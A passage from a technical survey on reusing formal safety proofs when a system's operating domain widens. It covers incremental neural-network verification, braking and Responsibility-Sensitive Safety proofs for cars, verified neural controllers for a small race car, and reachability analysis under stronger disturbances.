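The bounds at those leaves don't carry over, because each one limits the output only for inputs in D, and new inputs may fall into any leaf. If the domain in the example grows from [−1, 1] to [−1, 1.4], the case with the first neuron active now covers inputs from 0 to 1.4. Its bound rises to 1.4, the other bound stays at 1, and the proof succeeds without a new split. If the domain grows to [−1, 2], the first bound becomes 2, and the input x = 2 violates the specification.

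Widening can also make more neurons undecided. The old tree has no split for a neuron that was always inactive on D but can be active on Δ. The verifier has to over-approximate that neuron and perhaps split it, so the tree may grow.

Reusing the leaves may suit a wider domain better than it suits new weights. A verifier that starts at the leaves skips the inner nodes, where the bounds were too loose to prove the property on D. A larger domain normally makes bounds looser, so checking those nodes again would normally be wasted work. After a change of weights, an inner node might pass, and skipping it would make the verifier do unnecessary work on the leaves below.

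De Palma and Urban (2026) reused leaves in this way in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*. Their tool, FaVeX, looks for the input features that can vary without changing a classifier's answer. Each time the verifier succeeds, FaVeX lets more features vary, often just one more, so the next problem has a slightly wider domain.

In one example, the verifier FaVeX checked a small network trained on breast cancer data with nine input features. When six features could vary by up to 0.6, FaVeX split two neurons, which gave a search tree with three leaves. It then started from those three leaves when a seventh feature was also allowed to vary. FaVeX recalculates the bounds through the network for the new domain and then applies the stored splits.

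Reuse can also slow the search. FaVeX discards the leaves when there are too many. In its one-feature-at-a-time mode, it also discards them when the previous attempt timed out, because a verifier that started from that unfinished tree would probably time out too.

FaVeX also reuses its search for counterexamples. It starts from the earlier input that came closest to changing the classifier's answer and varies only the newly added features. This covers a small part of the wider domain, so it can find a violation quickly but can't show that none exists.

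FaVeX as a whole was up to 13 times as fast as earlier algorithms on networks with 20 ReLU neurons and up to 16 times as fast on networks with 100. Much of that speedup does not come from stored leaves. On the smaller networks, FaVeX passes each problem to an exact solver before any splitting, so it has no leaves to store, and De Palma and Urban attribute most of the speedup there to the counterexample search.

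### Stored conflicts

A verifier can also store its conclusions about the cases it examined. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, a conflict is a combination of neuron states, such as "neuron 3 active and neuron 7 inactive", that the verifier has shown cannot lead to a bad output, either because no input in the domain produces the combination or because every input that does is safe.

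In later problems on the same network, the verifier skips every case that contains a stored combination. It can also use a stored combination to avoid splitting a neuron. For example, if the combination is neuron 3 active and neuron 7 inactive, any violation in a case where neuron 3 is active must have neuron 7 active, so the verifier doesn't need to split neuron 7.

The paper proves that a conflict stays valid if the new domain lies inside the old one and the new set of bad outputs lies inside the old set. Any input in the smaller domain that had the forbidden combination and produced a bad output would also belong to the larger domain, where the verifier had already ruled it out. Conflicts therefore stay valid when a domain shrinks, or when engineers relax the specification so that fewer outputs count as bad, for example by raising an output ceiling.

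The experiments covered three tasks in which later problems are narrower than earlier ones:

- **Finding how far an image can change before its class does.** The verifier tries different sizes of disturbance, and each attempt reuses conflicts from attempts with larger disturbances. On 1,000 handwritten digits, the average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speedup of 1.35 times. The verifier found the answer for 185 images instead of 160 before the time limit.
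- **Dividing a hard problem by its inputs.** If an attempt runs out of time, the verifier halves the input region and gives both halves the conflicts it has found so far. On 491 problems from the training of a safety certificate for a spacecraft-docking controller, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, or 1.92 times as fast.
- **Finding which parts of a traffic-sign image determine its class.** Reuse reduced the average explanation only from 848.5 features to 844.2, though the verifier usually reached small explanations sooner. The comparison covers 70 of 1,000 images, because the others produced no conflicts to reuse.

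Widening a domain reverses the condition in the theorem. Suppose f(x) = 1 + ReLU(x − 2) must stay at or below 1.5. On [0, 1], x − 2 is negative, so the neuron is never active and the verifier can store "active" as a conflict. On [0, 3], the neuron is active when x > 2. A verifier that reused the conflict would examine only the inactive case, find an upper bound of 1 and report a proof. But f(3) = 2, so the property is false. Cheng and Yan's warning about solver cuts concerns the same error.

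Conflicts about states that do occur can fail in the same way. In the earlier example, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], the first neuron can be active, but every input that activates it is safe, so "first neuron active" is a valid conflict. Reusing that conflict on [−1, 2] would make the verifier miss the violation at x = 2.

A conflict found on the original domain D is valid on D ∪ Δ if it is also valid on the added inputs Δ, so engineers could recheck each conflict on Δ alone. The learned-conflicts method doesn't include this check, which would help only if it took less time than the conflicts save. Engineers could instead try to prove the property on the whole widened domain first. Even if that attempt runs out of time, the conflicts it finds are valid on every part of the domain, including Δ, just as conflicts found on an input region remain valid when the verifier halves that region.

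### Proofs shared between regions

The templates of Fischer and colleagues also store a conclusion, but it stays true when the domain is widened because it is about the values at a hidden layer, not the inputs that produced them. A conflict is a claim about the inputs in D, so adding inputs can make it false.

A template can cover a region that overlaps little or not at all with the one it came from. For rotated images, Fischer and colleagues divided the range of angles into small intervals, each with its own set of images. A 2 × 2 patch can occupy 729 positions on a 28 × 28 image. Each position needs its own proof, but a few templates may work for many of them.

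Templates save more time when they are in an earlier layer and when more regions match them. Apart from the time needed to build and compare templates, the verifier needs a fraction ρk/L + (1 − ρ) of the original time, where L is the number of layers, k is the layer with the templates, and ρ is the share of regions that match. With templates halfway through the network and 80% of regions matching, the fraction is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6, so verification runs about 1.7 times as fast.

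### Current scale and better verifiers

Developers of neural network verifiers compare their tools each year at the VNN-COMP competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, held in Lisbon. The organisers ran every tool on standard cloud hardware, with common file formats for networks and specifications, to compare speed and the ability to handle large problems. The previous round had eight teams and 25 sets of test problems, 16 regular and 9 extended (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

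The competition's test problems have included the collision-avoidance networks in IVAN's table, with 300 neurons each, and the digit classifier from the first learned-conflicts task, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. De Palma and Urban tested their verifier on networks as large as a seven-layer convolutional image classifier with about 230,000 ReLU neurons and 17 million parameters. For three images of digits, their verifier proved that the class stays the same while an average of 332 of the 784 pixels vary by up to 0.25, which took about four hours per image. Similar proofs for colour photographs took about seven hours.

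Within the time limit, the learned-conflicts verifier found the largest safe disturbance for fewer than one image in five on the VNN-COMP digit classifier, which has only 512 neurons. The two tasks differ, but De Palma and Urban also point out that difficulty depends mainly on how many neurons behave nonlinearly, not on the total number. They took their large network from earlier work that had trained it to be provably robust.

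A larger domain usually leaves more neurons undecided, so a verifier that succeeds on a narrow domain may fail on the same network when the domain grows. Most of the image proofs here also concern small changes to one picture, a much narrower domain than, say, every view of a road in the rain.

A better search method can save more time than reusing an earlier search on some problems. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, changed only the order in which a verifier visits the cases, starting with those most likely to contain a counterexample. On 690 problems, this made verification up to 25 times as fast for digits and up to 80 times as fast for colour photographs.

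Those are the best results, whereas IVAN's table gives overall figures for each network, and the 1.35 and 1.92 for learned conflicts are averages. The new order also helped most when the property was false, because the search ends at the first counterexample, whereas proving a true property requires the verifier to settle every leaf, whatever the order. After a widening, a good search order therefore helps most if the new inputs contain a violation, while stored splits can also speed up the proof when there is no violation.

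The two kinds of improvement can in principle be combined, since IVAN works with any branch-and-bound verifier, but IVAN's speedups may not carry over to faster verifiers. For the digit and photograph networks, IVAN's baseline used a linear-programming solver on a 64-core processor, whereas the verifier in FaVeX bounds up to 2,000 cases at once on a graphics processor.

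## A braking rule carried from dry roads to wet ones

Neural network verifiers calculate with fixed numbers, so they must recompute most of their bounds when the operating domain widens. A proof about a simple physical law can instead represent a quantity with a variable and hold for all its values. Braking is a convenient example because the proof is short and a wet road changes only one number.

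### One proof for every level of grip

A car drives towards an obstacle at speed v and is a distance d away from it. Its brakes reduce the speed at a constant rate b, in metres per second squared (m/s²). The car needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so it avoids the obstacle if

v²/(2b) ≤ d, or equivalently v² ≤ 2bd.

The proof uses v² ≤ 2bd as an invariant. During braking, v falls at rate b, so v² falls at rate 2bv. The distance d shrinks at rate v, so 2bd also falls at rate 2bv. If the inequality is true when braking starts, it stays true until the car stops. Since v² ≥ 0 and b > 0, the inequality also means d can't be negative, so the car never passes the obstacle.

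The proof relies on only one fact about b, that it is a positive constant. On a dry road b might be 8 m/s², so a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) needs 25 m to stop. On a wet road with b = 4 m/s² it needs 50 m. Engineers only have to put the new value of b into the old rule.

The rule is stricter on wet roads. With 30 m of road ahead, a car at 20 m/s is safe in the dry but not in the wet. A car that kept using b = 8 in the rain could crash even though the proof contains no error. Someone therefore has to measure b for each surface, and the car has to detect which value applies.

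The proof does not cover some conditions. On an icy slope the brakes may not slow the car at all, in which case b is not above 0 and the last step of the proof fails. If the grip changes while the car is braking, b is not constant.

### A dry road that ends in a wet stretch

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s on a dry surface, 30 m from the obstacle, but the last 25 m of road before the obstacle are wet. The dry rule allows this state because the car's stopping distance on a dry road, 25 m, is less than 30 m.

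Braking on the 5 m of dry road reduces v² from 400 by 2 × 8 × 5 = 80, to 320, so the car enters the wet part at 17.9 m/s. Braking on the 25 m of wet road reduces v² by another 2 × 4 × 25 = 200, to 120, so the car hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s, or 39 km/h.

Both proofs are still valid, but neither covers this car. The dry proof assumes that the car brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops, and the wet proof assumes 4 m/s² until it stops, but this car changes from one rate to the other partway. To combine the proofs, engineers need a handover condition, which requires the car to leave the dry part in a state that the wet rule allows. Here that means v² ≤ 2 × 4 × 25 = 200, or at most 14.1 m/s on entering the wet part. Braking on the dry part reduces v² by 80, so v² must be at most 280 at the start, which is a speed of at most 16.7 m/s.

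Engineers could also avoid the handover by assuming the worst grip everywhere. If the brakes always achieve at least 4 m/s², the condition v² ≤ 8d holds throughout any mixture of dry and wet road, because on the dry parts v² falls faster than 8d does. The proof must be slightly more general, allowing b to vary but not to drop below a minimum.

| Rule | Highest speed allowed 30 m from the obstacle | Safe if the last 25 m are wet? |
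|---|---|---|
| Dry rule (b = 8) | 21.9 m/s | No |
| Lowest grip everywhere (b = 4) | 15.5 m/s | Yes |
| Dry and wet parts with a handover | 16.7 m/s | Yes |

The handover lets the car drive a little faster, but it requires knowing how much of the road ahead is wet. The lowest-grip rule needs only a minimum value for b.

### Differential dynamic logic

A car's computer makes decisions at separate moments, while the car itself moves continuously. Engineers call a system that mixes the two a hybrid system. Differential dynamic logic, which the computer scientist André Platzer developed, is a formal language for stating and proving claims about hybrid systems, and KeYmaera X is a proof assistant for it. In this logic the braking claim is

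b > 0 ∧ v² ≤ 2bd → [d′ = −v, v′ = −b & v ≥ 0] d ≥ 0.

The part before the arrow is the assumption, and the square brackets contain the environment model. In the model, d′ and v′ are the rates of change of distance and speed, and "v ≥ 0" keeps the braking car from rolling backwards. The formula means that d ≥ 0 is true after every run of this model. A run may end at any moment, so the claim covers the whole braking manoeuvre.

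A fuller model runs a controller, then the physics, and repeats both any number of times. In the model from *Refactoring, Refinement, and Reasoning* (Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer, 2014), a car may accelerate if a safety test permits it, stay still if already stopped, or brake at any time. The proof holds whichever option the controller picks, so it covers every controller that picks only from these options. Such a set of permitted actions is called a control envelope.

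Real controllers decide only at intervals, and the safety test must allow for this. Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, consider a car that accelerates at rate A, brakes at rate B and decides at least every T seconds. Under their rule it may accelerate only if its distance to the stopping point is more than

v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv).

The second term covers the distance the car travels while accelerating for one interval and the extra braking distance that the higher speed requires. With A = 2 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, a car at 20 m/s needs 27.5 m on the dry road and 53.0 m on the wet one. The rule holds for all positive values of A, B and T.

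The handover condition comes from a basic rule of the logic. A claim φ holds after program α followed by program β exactly when α always ends in a state from which β always leads to φ. If α is braking on the dry part and β is braking on the wet part, a KeYmaera X user has to prove that the car enters the wet part at no more than 14.1 m/s. This proof obligation arises only if the model contains both surfaces, so an engineer who writes separate models for dry and wet roads can complete both proofs without checking the speed at which the car enters the wet part.

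### Changing a model and keeping its proof

Mitsch and colleagues worked out which changes to a hybrid model create new proof obligations. Safety claims need no new proof after a change that only removes behaviour, such as deleting one of the controller's options or adding a restriction to the physics, because every run of the new model is also a run of the old one.

Adding behaviour needs a proof, but often a small one. In the example, the car gets a fourth option, braking at half strength. This makes the stopping distance v²/B instead of v²/(2B), so the car may use the new option only if that distance is available. The engineers need to show only that the new option preserves the invariant. They can use the existing proof as an assumption for the three old options, so KeYmaera X doesn't have to prove them again.

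With B = 8, half-strength braking is 4 m/s², the same as full braking on the wet road. The controller checks for enough room before it chooses to brake gently, but a wet surface reduces the braking without any such check, so the old invariant, v² ≤ 16d, fails. On the wet part, v² falls at rate 8v while 16d falls at rate 16v, so v² can end up larger than 16d. The condition v² ≤ 8d holds on both surfaces, but the engineers then have to prove it for the old options too, which takes one line in this example.

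Widening an environment model usually adds behaviour that the controller can't prevent, so it is one of the changes that require further proof. Mitsch and colleagues warn that a restriction on the physics can make a proof succeed by excluding behaviour that occurs in reality. They describe a change that restores this behaviour and the proof obligation it creates.

Prebet and Platzer made such changes more reliable. The 2014 method worked outside the logic, so its users had to trust whatever program applied the changes. In the newer work, each change is a statement that KeYmaera X itself proves. One test was ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. An earlier formal verification had produced two descriptions of the safe region, a clear one that was slow to evaluate and another that an aircraft computer could evaluate quickly. The two are equivalent only under certain starting conditions,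 so transferring the safety proof from one to the other had taken over 200 proof commands, compared with 16 using the new method.

This saving came from replacing one description with an equivalent one. Prebet and Platzer say that their method can't directly prove changes that add behaviour. They suggest isolating the new behaviour so that only that part needs a safety proof, but the method doesn't yet do this.

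Contracts between components, which Prebet and Platzer mention as a related method, also limit how much must be proved again. Suppose a brake supplier guarantees braking of 8 m/s² on dry roads but only 4 m/s² on wet ones. The braking rule's proof still holds because it covers any positive braking rate b, but a component's proof that used the number 8 directly needs repair.

In *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving*, Burgio, Ferrando and Villani (2024) recommend contracts for self-driving cars because the parts come from different, sometimes competing companies, which may not reveal how the parts work. They add that the method depends on accurate assumptions, which are hard to guarantee in practice.

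### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

On a real road the obstacle is often another moving car. Researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) for such situations. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes an RSS rule as a condition that the car can check immediately from current speeds and positions, paired with a "proper response", which the car carries out when the condition is about to fail. The proof shows that a car which starts the response while the condition holds will not collide.

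For a car following another in the same lane, the condition is that the gap must be larger than

max(0, v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)).

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car takes up to ρ seconds to react and may accelerate at up to a during that time, then brakes comfortably at b_min. The front car may brake as hard as b_max. Hasuo cites the example values ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². With these values, if both cars travel at 20 m/s, the gap must exceed 34 m.

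These four parameters are bounds that the proof assumes. According to Hasuo, their values depend on traffic laws, regional customs and the vehicle's specifications, so moving to another country may change the values without changing the proof. For rain, suppose the rear car can count on braking at only 2 m/s², while the front car might still reach a dry patch and brake at 8 m/s². The required gap at 72 km/h then grows to 87 m. No handover condition is necessary, because each bound already covers the worst surface for that car. However, few drivers leave that much space at this speed, and other cars would keep merging into the gap.

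The proof doesn't cover all positive values either. It requires b_min to be smaller than b_max, an assumption that Hasuo calls crucial. If the rear car brakes less sharply than the front car, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops, so the proof only needs to cover these two moments. Suppose instead that a car with b_min = 8 follows a lorry with b_max = 4. The car drives at 20 m/s, the lorry at 16 m/s, and the car reacts instantly. The formula gives 25 − 32, which is negative, so it would allow any gap above 0. But the car gets 2 m closer before it has slowed to the lorry's speed. If the gap is 1 m, they collide while both are still moving, and the proof doesn't cover that moment.

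RSS also makes assumptions about other drivers, since no rule can protect a car if the vehicles around it close in from all sides. It relies on five informal principles:

- Don't hit the car in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on having right of way.
- Take care where visibility is poor.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

For each driving scenario, the proof turns the relevant principles into precise limits on what others may do, and its guarantee holds only if they stay within those limits. A car that obeys the rules can still be in an accident, but Hasuo argues that it won't be responsible.

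### Adding a driving scenario

New parameter values are enough as long as the scenario stays the same. A crossing or a lane change involves different movements and different duties for drivers, so it needs its own rule and proof. *A New Method for Mathematically Proving the Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (National Institute of Informatics, Japan, 2022) reports that RSS had until then covered only simple scenarios, such as following a car on a road without intersections.

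A team at the institute, led by Hasuo and working with the carmaker Mazda, extended the method to goal-aware RSS, whose rules also guarantee that the car reaches a goal. In their main example, a car on a motorway has to make an emergency stop at a given point on the hard shoulder, and must cross a lane of traffic to get there. A rule that only prevents collisions can leave the car stuck in its lane until it has passed the stopping point. To find room in the next lane, the car may have to speed up and merge ahead of another vehicle, but then it may be going too fast to stop in time.

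The team wrote the rules in an extension of Hoare logic. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) explains that a statement {A} α {B} : S has a condition A before the manoeuvre α and a condition B after it, as in Hoare logic, but also requires that α ends and that the safety condition S is true throughout. If {A} α {B} and {B} β {C} are both proved under the same S, then α followed by β takes the car safely from A to C. The shared condition B is a handover condition. In the braking example, A is "at most 16.7 m/s", B is "at most 14.1 m/s" and C is "stopped".

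To derive a rule, the team splits the scenario into sub-scenarios, such as changing to the second lane, changing to the shoulder and stopping. It chooses a response for each and then works backwards from the goal. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes the key step, in which each sub-scenario's starting condition must be strong enough for its response to reach its own goal and satisfy the starting condition of the next. The need to stop at the end limits how fast the car may enter the shoulder, which limits how fast it may change lanes, and so on back to the present moment. This produces one condition that the car can check before it begins.

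A scenario can have several workable plans, such as merging ahead of or behind another car. Each plan has its own proof and starting condition, and the car may begin whenever at least one condition is true. Adding a plan widens the domain without affecting the existing proofs, because the car picks one plan and carries it out to the end. Wet roads are harder to add because the surface can change halfway through a manoeuvre.

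According to the institute's release, rules "must be developed and proven for each and every one" of the possible scenarios. The developers estimate that a complex scenario takes a few weeks with their new method and its software, but the release does not break this estimate down by scenario. At three weeks each, fifty complex scenarios would take one team about three years. The rules don't depend on the make of car, so companies could share them. The team applied the logic's rules by hand and used Mathematica only for the algebra, so the few weeks did not include checking the whole derivation with a proof assistant.

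*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) presents the emergency stop as a case study for this divide-and-conquer approach. The intersection paper then applied the logic to the next type of scenario, and its rules again needed new proofs. The logic, the software and any sub-scenario that recurs with the same traffic around it carry over from one scenario to the next. Engineers can similarly chain proofs for a neural controller, one track segment after another.

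### A neural controller inside a proved envelope

Many modern controllers are neural networks, and KeYmaera X isn't suited to reasoning about thousands of neurons. Neural network verifiers can do that, but they don't model how the car moves. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) divide the work between the two kinds of tool.

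Their running example is a cruise control that follows a car driving at constant speed. The relative acceleration may lie anywhere between −B and A, and the controller decides at least every T seconds. The method has three steps:

1. **Prove the envelope.** KeYmaera X proves that every controller that stays inside the envelope avoids a collision, for a trip of any length. The proof uses an invariant that describes the states in which the car can still be kept safe.
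2. **Derive a monitor formula.** A method called ModelPlex turns the proved model into a formula that tests, for a given state, whether an action is inside the envelope.
3. **Check the network.** A verifier searches for a state that satisfies the invariant and in which the network's output fails the monitor formula.

If no such state exists, a theorem in the paper guarantees that the network-controlled car is as safe as the envelope. The verifier never has to simulate the car's movement. Methods that do simulate it usually prove safety only for a limited time, because their errors accumulate.

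The formulas contain products such as v², which most network verifiers can't handle, so Teuber and colleagues built a tool that breaks each question into linear ones and examines possible counterexamples exactly. They tried it on cruise control, steering with uncertain measurements, and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. For the last, they proved some scenarios safe, and in the unsafe ones they found all the regions where the network gives bad advice.

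Suppose the car now also has to drive on wet roads, so B falls from 8 to 4. The envelope proof remains valid because it treats B as a symbol. The network check is no longer valid, because the network contains fixed numbers and the verifier compared it with a formula for B = 8. Under the acceleration rule above, a car closing in at 20 m/s from 52 m away may accelerate on a dry road, where the limit is 27.5 m, but not on a wet road, where the limit is 53.0 m. A network that accelerates in this state would therefore pass the check for B = 8 but fail the one for B = 4.

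| What changes | Envelope proof | Monitor formula | Network check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B or T takes another value that the proof allows | Keep | Insert the new value | Repeat |
| Developers retrain the network | Keep | Keep | Repeat |
| The front car may brake | Redo | Derive again | Repeat |
| Grip may change during a run | Extend to a minimum grip or add a handover | Derive again | Repeat |

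Sometimes only part of the check needs repeating. If B rises, for example because the car gets better brakes, the old actions should remain acceptable in the old states, so only the newly permitted states, closer to the car in front, need checking. If B falls, fewer states need checking, but the envelope allows fewer actions in each, so the old result doesn't carry over. Engineers who expect several road surfaces could add grip as an input to the network and check the whole range from 4 to 8 at once. That check would still cover only runs with constant grip, so it wouldn't rule out the crash on the half-wet road.

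### Monitors derived from the model

The car can also evaluate the monitor formula at runtime, each time the network proposes an action. If the action lies outside the envelope, the car brakes instead, which the envelope always permits. Because ModelPlex derives the formula from the proved model, engineers don't have to write the monitor by hand and then show separately that it matches the proof.

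RSS rules work the same way. A complex planner drives the car while the RSS condition holds, and a simple controller carries out the proper response when the condition is about to fail. Engineers call this a simplex architecture. The safety proof covers the switch and the simple controller but not the planner, so developers can retrain the planner for a new district without proving anything about it. However, a planner unsuited to the district will cause frequent sudden braking, and someone still has to extend the rules that the switch enforces to cover the new district.

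A monitor that checks the controller's actions can't detect a wrong value of b, because it uses the same value. The car could compare its measured deceleration with the assumed 8 m/s² every time it brakes. On the half-wet road, this would reveal a mismatch only once the car had reached the water, at 17.9 m/s with 25 m left, when it needs 40 m to stop. At 20 m/s the car needs 12.5 m of dry road to slow to the handover speed of 14.1 m/s, so a useful monitor has to detect the water while the car is at least 37.5 m from the obstacle, with a rain sensor, a camera or a map.

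Those sources can be wrong. Burgio and colleagues point out that perception software based on machine learning gives answers with varying confidence, and they call for monitors that account for this uncertainty, since ordinary ones treat each reading as fact. Their test vehicle also receives data from cameras on poles in the city of Modena, which detect pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. A similar system could report a wet surface ahead, but then the guarantee would also depend on the cameras and the mobile network. Without reliable information about the surface, the braking rule has to use the lowest grip the car might meet, which in the example limits its speed to 15.5 m/s at 30 m from the obstacle.

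## Learned controllers given new track segments or stronger disturbances

Some neural controllers have no proved envelope around them. To show that such a controller never steers a car into a wall, a verifier usually over-approximates the set of states the car could reach at each time step. After a few seconds of simulated driving, this set may be too loose to prove anything, which makes long tracks hard to verify even without new kinds of corners.

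### A track built from verified segments

Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, kept the calculations short by dividing the track into segments. They simulated the F1/10, a small autonomous race car that navigates between walls using LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with lasers. The simulated car drives at up to 2.4 m/s, and its controller sets the steering ten times a second. Tracks are 1.5 m wide and combine five types of segment: straights, and turns of 90 or 120 degrees to the left or right.

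Each type has an entry region and an exit region, which are sets of positions, headings and speeds. The guarantee rests on two kinds of proof obligation:

- From every state in a segment's entry region, the car reaches the exit region without touching a wall.
- Every state in an exit region also lies in the entry region of whichever segment comes next.

The second is a handover condition, like the speed limit at the edge of the wet road. Together they cover any sequence of the five types, so the number of proofs doesn't grow with the number of corners.

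Because any segment type can follow any other, all five share one entry region. The region is 8 cm wide and allows headings within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead. It is 24 cm long because the car travels that far between steering decisions. An algorithm found the region by starting with small boxes and simulating runs from random states. Whenever a run ended outside the next box, the algorithm enlarged that box. A verifier then had to prove the result for slightly larger boxes.

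Straights can have any length above a minimum, so the proof for them uses induction. The verifier shows that the car settles into a narrow set of sideways positions and headings. It then shows that a car in this set returns to it a few steps later, further down the track. LiDAR readings don't depend on how far along a straight the car is, so proving one such cycle is enough.

The table gives the verification times. The verifier divided each entry region into small parts and ran a separate proof for each. Each total is the number of proofs multiplied by the average time per proof.

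| Segment | Proofs | Average time per proof | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 degrees right | 1,000 | 5.80 hours | 5,800 hours |
| 90 degrees left | 1,000 | 7.08 hours | 7,080 hours |
| 120 degrees right | 1,000 | 12.22 hours | 12,220 hours |
| 120 degrees left | 1,000 | 11.41 hours | 11,410 hours |
| Straight, settling | 20 | 0.93 hours | 19 hours |
| Straight, repeating cycle | 1 | 0.04 hours | 0.04 hours |

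On the team's 80-core machine, this comes to at least 19 days. The neural networks account for only about 5% of the time for the turns. Much of the difficulty comes from the LiDAR, because when a ray might hit either of two walls, the verifier has to follow both cases. Some proofs split into more than 70 cases and took over 60 hours. When the controller received the car's true position instead of LiDAR readings, the 90-degree right turn took 24 proofs of about four minutes each, or less than two hours in total.

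### Adding a segment type

Ivanov and colleagues did not add a sixth type of track segment, but their proof obligations show what adding one, such as a hairpin bend, would require. Engineers would train a steering network for the hairpin, prove that the car gets from its entry region to its exit region, and show that the exit region fits inside the shared entry region. If it doesn't fit, they would have to enlarge the shared region. Cars could then enter the five old types from new states, so all the old proofs would have to be revisited.

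The old proofs may no longer hold even if the exit region fits. The controller's mode predictor, a group of networks, uses LiDAR readings to choose which steering network to run. It can choose wrongly because the LiDAR's range is only 5 m, so a sharp turn can look like a straight until the car gets closer. Each segment's proof therefore covers the whole controller, including the predictor's mistakes. For the same reason, left and right turns need separate proofs, although the steering networks for one side are mirror images of those for the other.

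Engineers would probably have to retrain the predictor to recognise hairpins, and the proofs for the old turns would not cover the resulting controller. Adding a segment type could therefore take as much work as the original verification, plus any failed attempts. Ivanov and colleagues had to repeat their procedure three or four times, with different training rewards, before a controller passed. If the existing networks already drive the new segment safely, only that segment needs a proof, which takes much less work.

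*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) also treats each segment of an F1/10 track separately, but it assumes a perfect mode predictor. Under that assumption, the old segments' proofs would stay valid when a new segment type is added. The guarantee would not hold when the predictor picks the wrong mode, a case that the 2021 proofs cover.

### The modelled and the real LiDAR

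The 2021 proofs assume that every ray returns the exact distance to the nearest wall, up to the 5 m limit. They also use 21 rays, whereas the real sensor has 1,081. *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) tested a similar model on a real car. The researchers trained twelve controllers for a single right-angle turn and tried to verify each one. The verifier succeeded on seven, ran out of time on four and crashed on one. With 41 rays, the verifier was tried on two controllers. It verified 98 of 100 parts of one but could not finish the remaining parts in 24 hours, and it failed on the other. With 61 rays, it failed on both.

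They then drove each of the twelve controllers ten times through a real corridor of the same dimensions, first with most reflective surfaces covered and then without covers. When a ray bounces off a shiny surface, the sensor reports open space where there is a wall. The table groups the crash-free runs by whether the verifier had succeeded.

| Controllers | Surfaces covered | Surfaces uncovered |
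|---|---|---|
| Seven verified | 64 of 70 runs safe | 47 of 70 runs safe |
| Five not verified | 45 of 50 runs safe | 29 of 50 runs safe |

Ivanov and colleagues concluded that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour when reflective surfaces are covered. The figures don't support this well, since the unverified controllers did equally well there. The figures do suggest that the LiDAR model is fairly accurate when there are few reflections. In the uncovered corridor, one verified controller crashed in all ten runs.

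The difficulty of the proof may be more informative. For five of the controllers, the verifier completed the proof by dividing the starting positions into pieces of 0.5 cm, and these controllers were safe in 45 of 50 runs with uncovered surfaces. Two others needed pieces of 0.2 cm and were safe in 2 of 20 runs. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network that needs a finer division is more sensitive to disturbed inputs. However, the two groups were trained with different algorithms, which may explain the difference.

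The domain of these controllers cannot be widened to reflective corridors, because the property is false there. When the researchers removed five rays near the corner in simulation, four of the controllers were safe in 24% to 83% of runs. The researchers could not train a network that handled the missing rays. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) addresses the same problem by using a classifier to model the sensor noise, so that a verifier can account for it.

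### Safe states under a stronger disturbance

New corridors add places to the domain, while stronger wind changes what can happen in the existing places, including those that engineers had already proved safe. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the states from which a controller can keep the system safe against any disturbance within a given bound. It treats the problem as a game in which the controller steers the system away from an unsafe zone and the disturbance pushes the system toward it.

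Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*, give the example of an object on a line that can accelerate at up to 1 in either direction and must stay out of the zone between −2 and 2. Without a disturbance, an object approaching at speed 2 needs 2²/2 = 2 units to stop, so it is safe if it is more than 2 units from the zone. If a current can also carry the object at a speed of up to 1, the worst case is a steady current towards the zone, and the object needs (2 + 1)²/2 = 4.5 units. With a current of up to 4, it needs 18.

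The operating domain here includes both disturbances and states, and allowing stronger disturbances shrinks the set of safe states. An object that is 10 units away at speed 2 is safe in still water but not in the strongest current. A better controller or proof cannot change that, because the method already assumes the best possible control. Engineers must either give up those states or give the system stronger control inputs.

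To compute the safe states, the method assigns each state a value, which is the smallest distance the object will ever be from the unsafe zone if both sides play perfectly. It starts with the current distances and works backwards in time on a grid, updating the values until they stop changing. States with a positive value are safe forever. The values also yield a controller, which can do anything while the state is well inside the safe set but must take the best evasive action at the set's edge.

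The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With ten points per variable, six variables need a million grid points and ten variables need ten billion. According to *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022), traditional methods are mostly limited to systems with six variables.

### Starting from the old solution

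When the disturbance bound changes, the standard method starts again from the distances. Herbert and colleagues instead start from the old solution, which is called warm starting. They prove that the result never marks a dangerous state as safe, whatever the starting values. It can, however, mark safe states as dangerous.

They also prove that the result is exact, up to numerical error, if no starting value is lower than the true one. This condition holds when the disturbance gets stronger, the unsafe zone grows or the control gets weaker, because these changes can only lower the true values. The old values are then at worst too high, and the calculation corrects them downwards.

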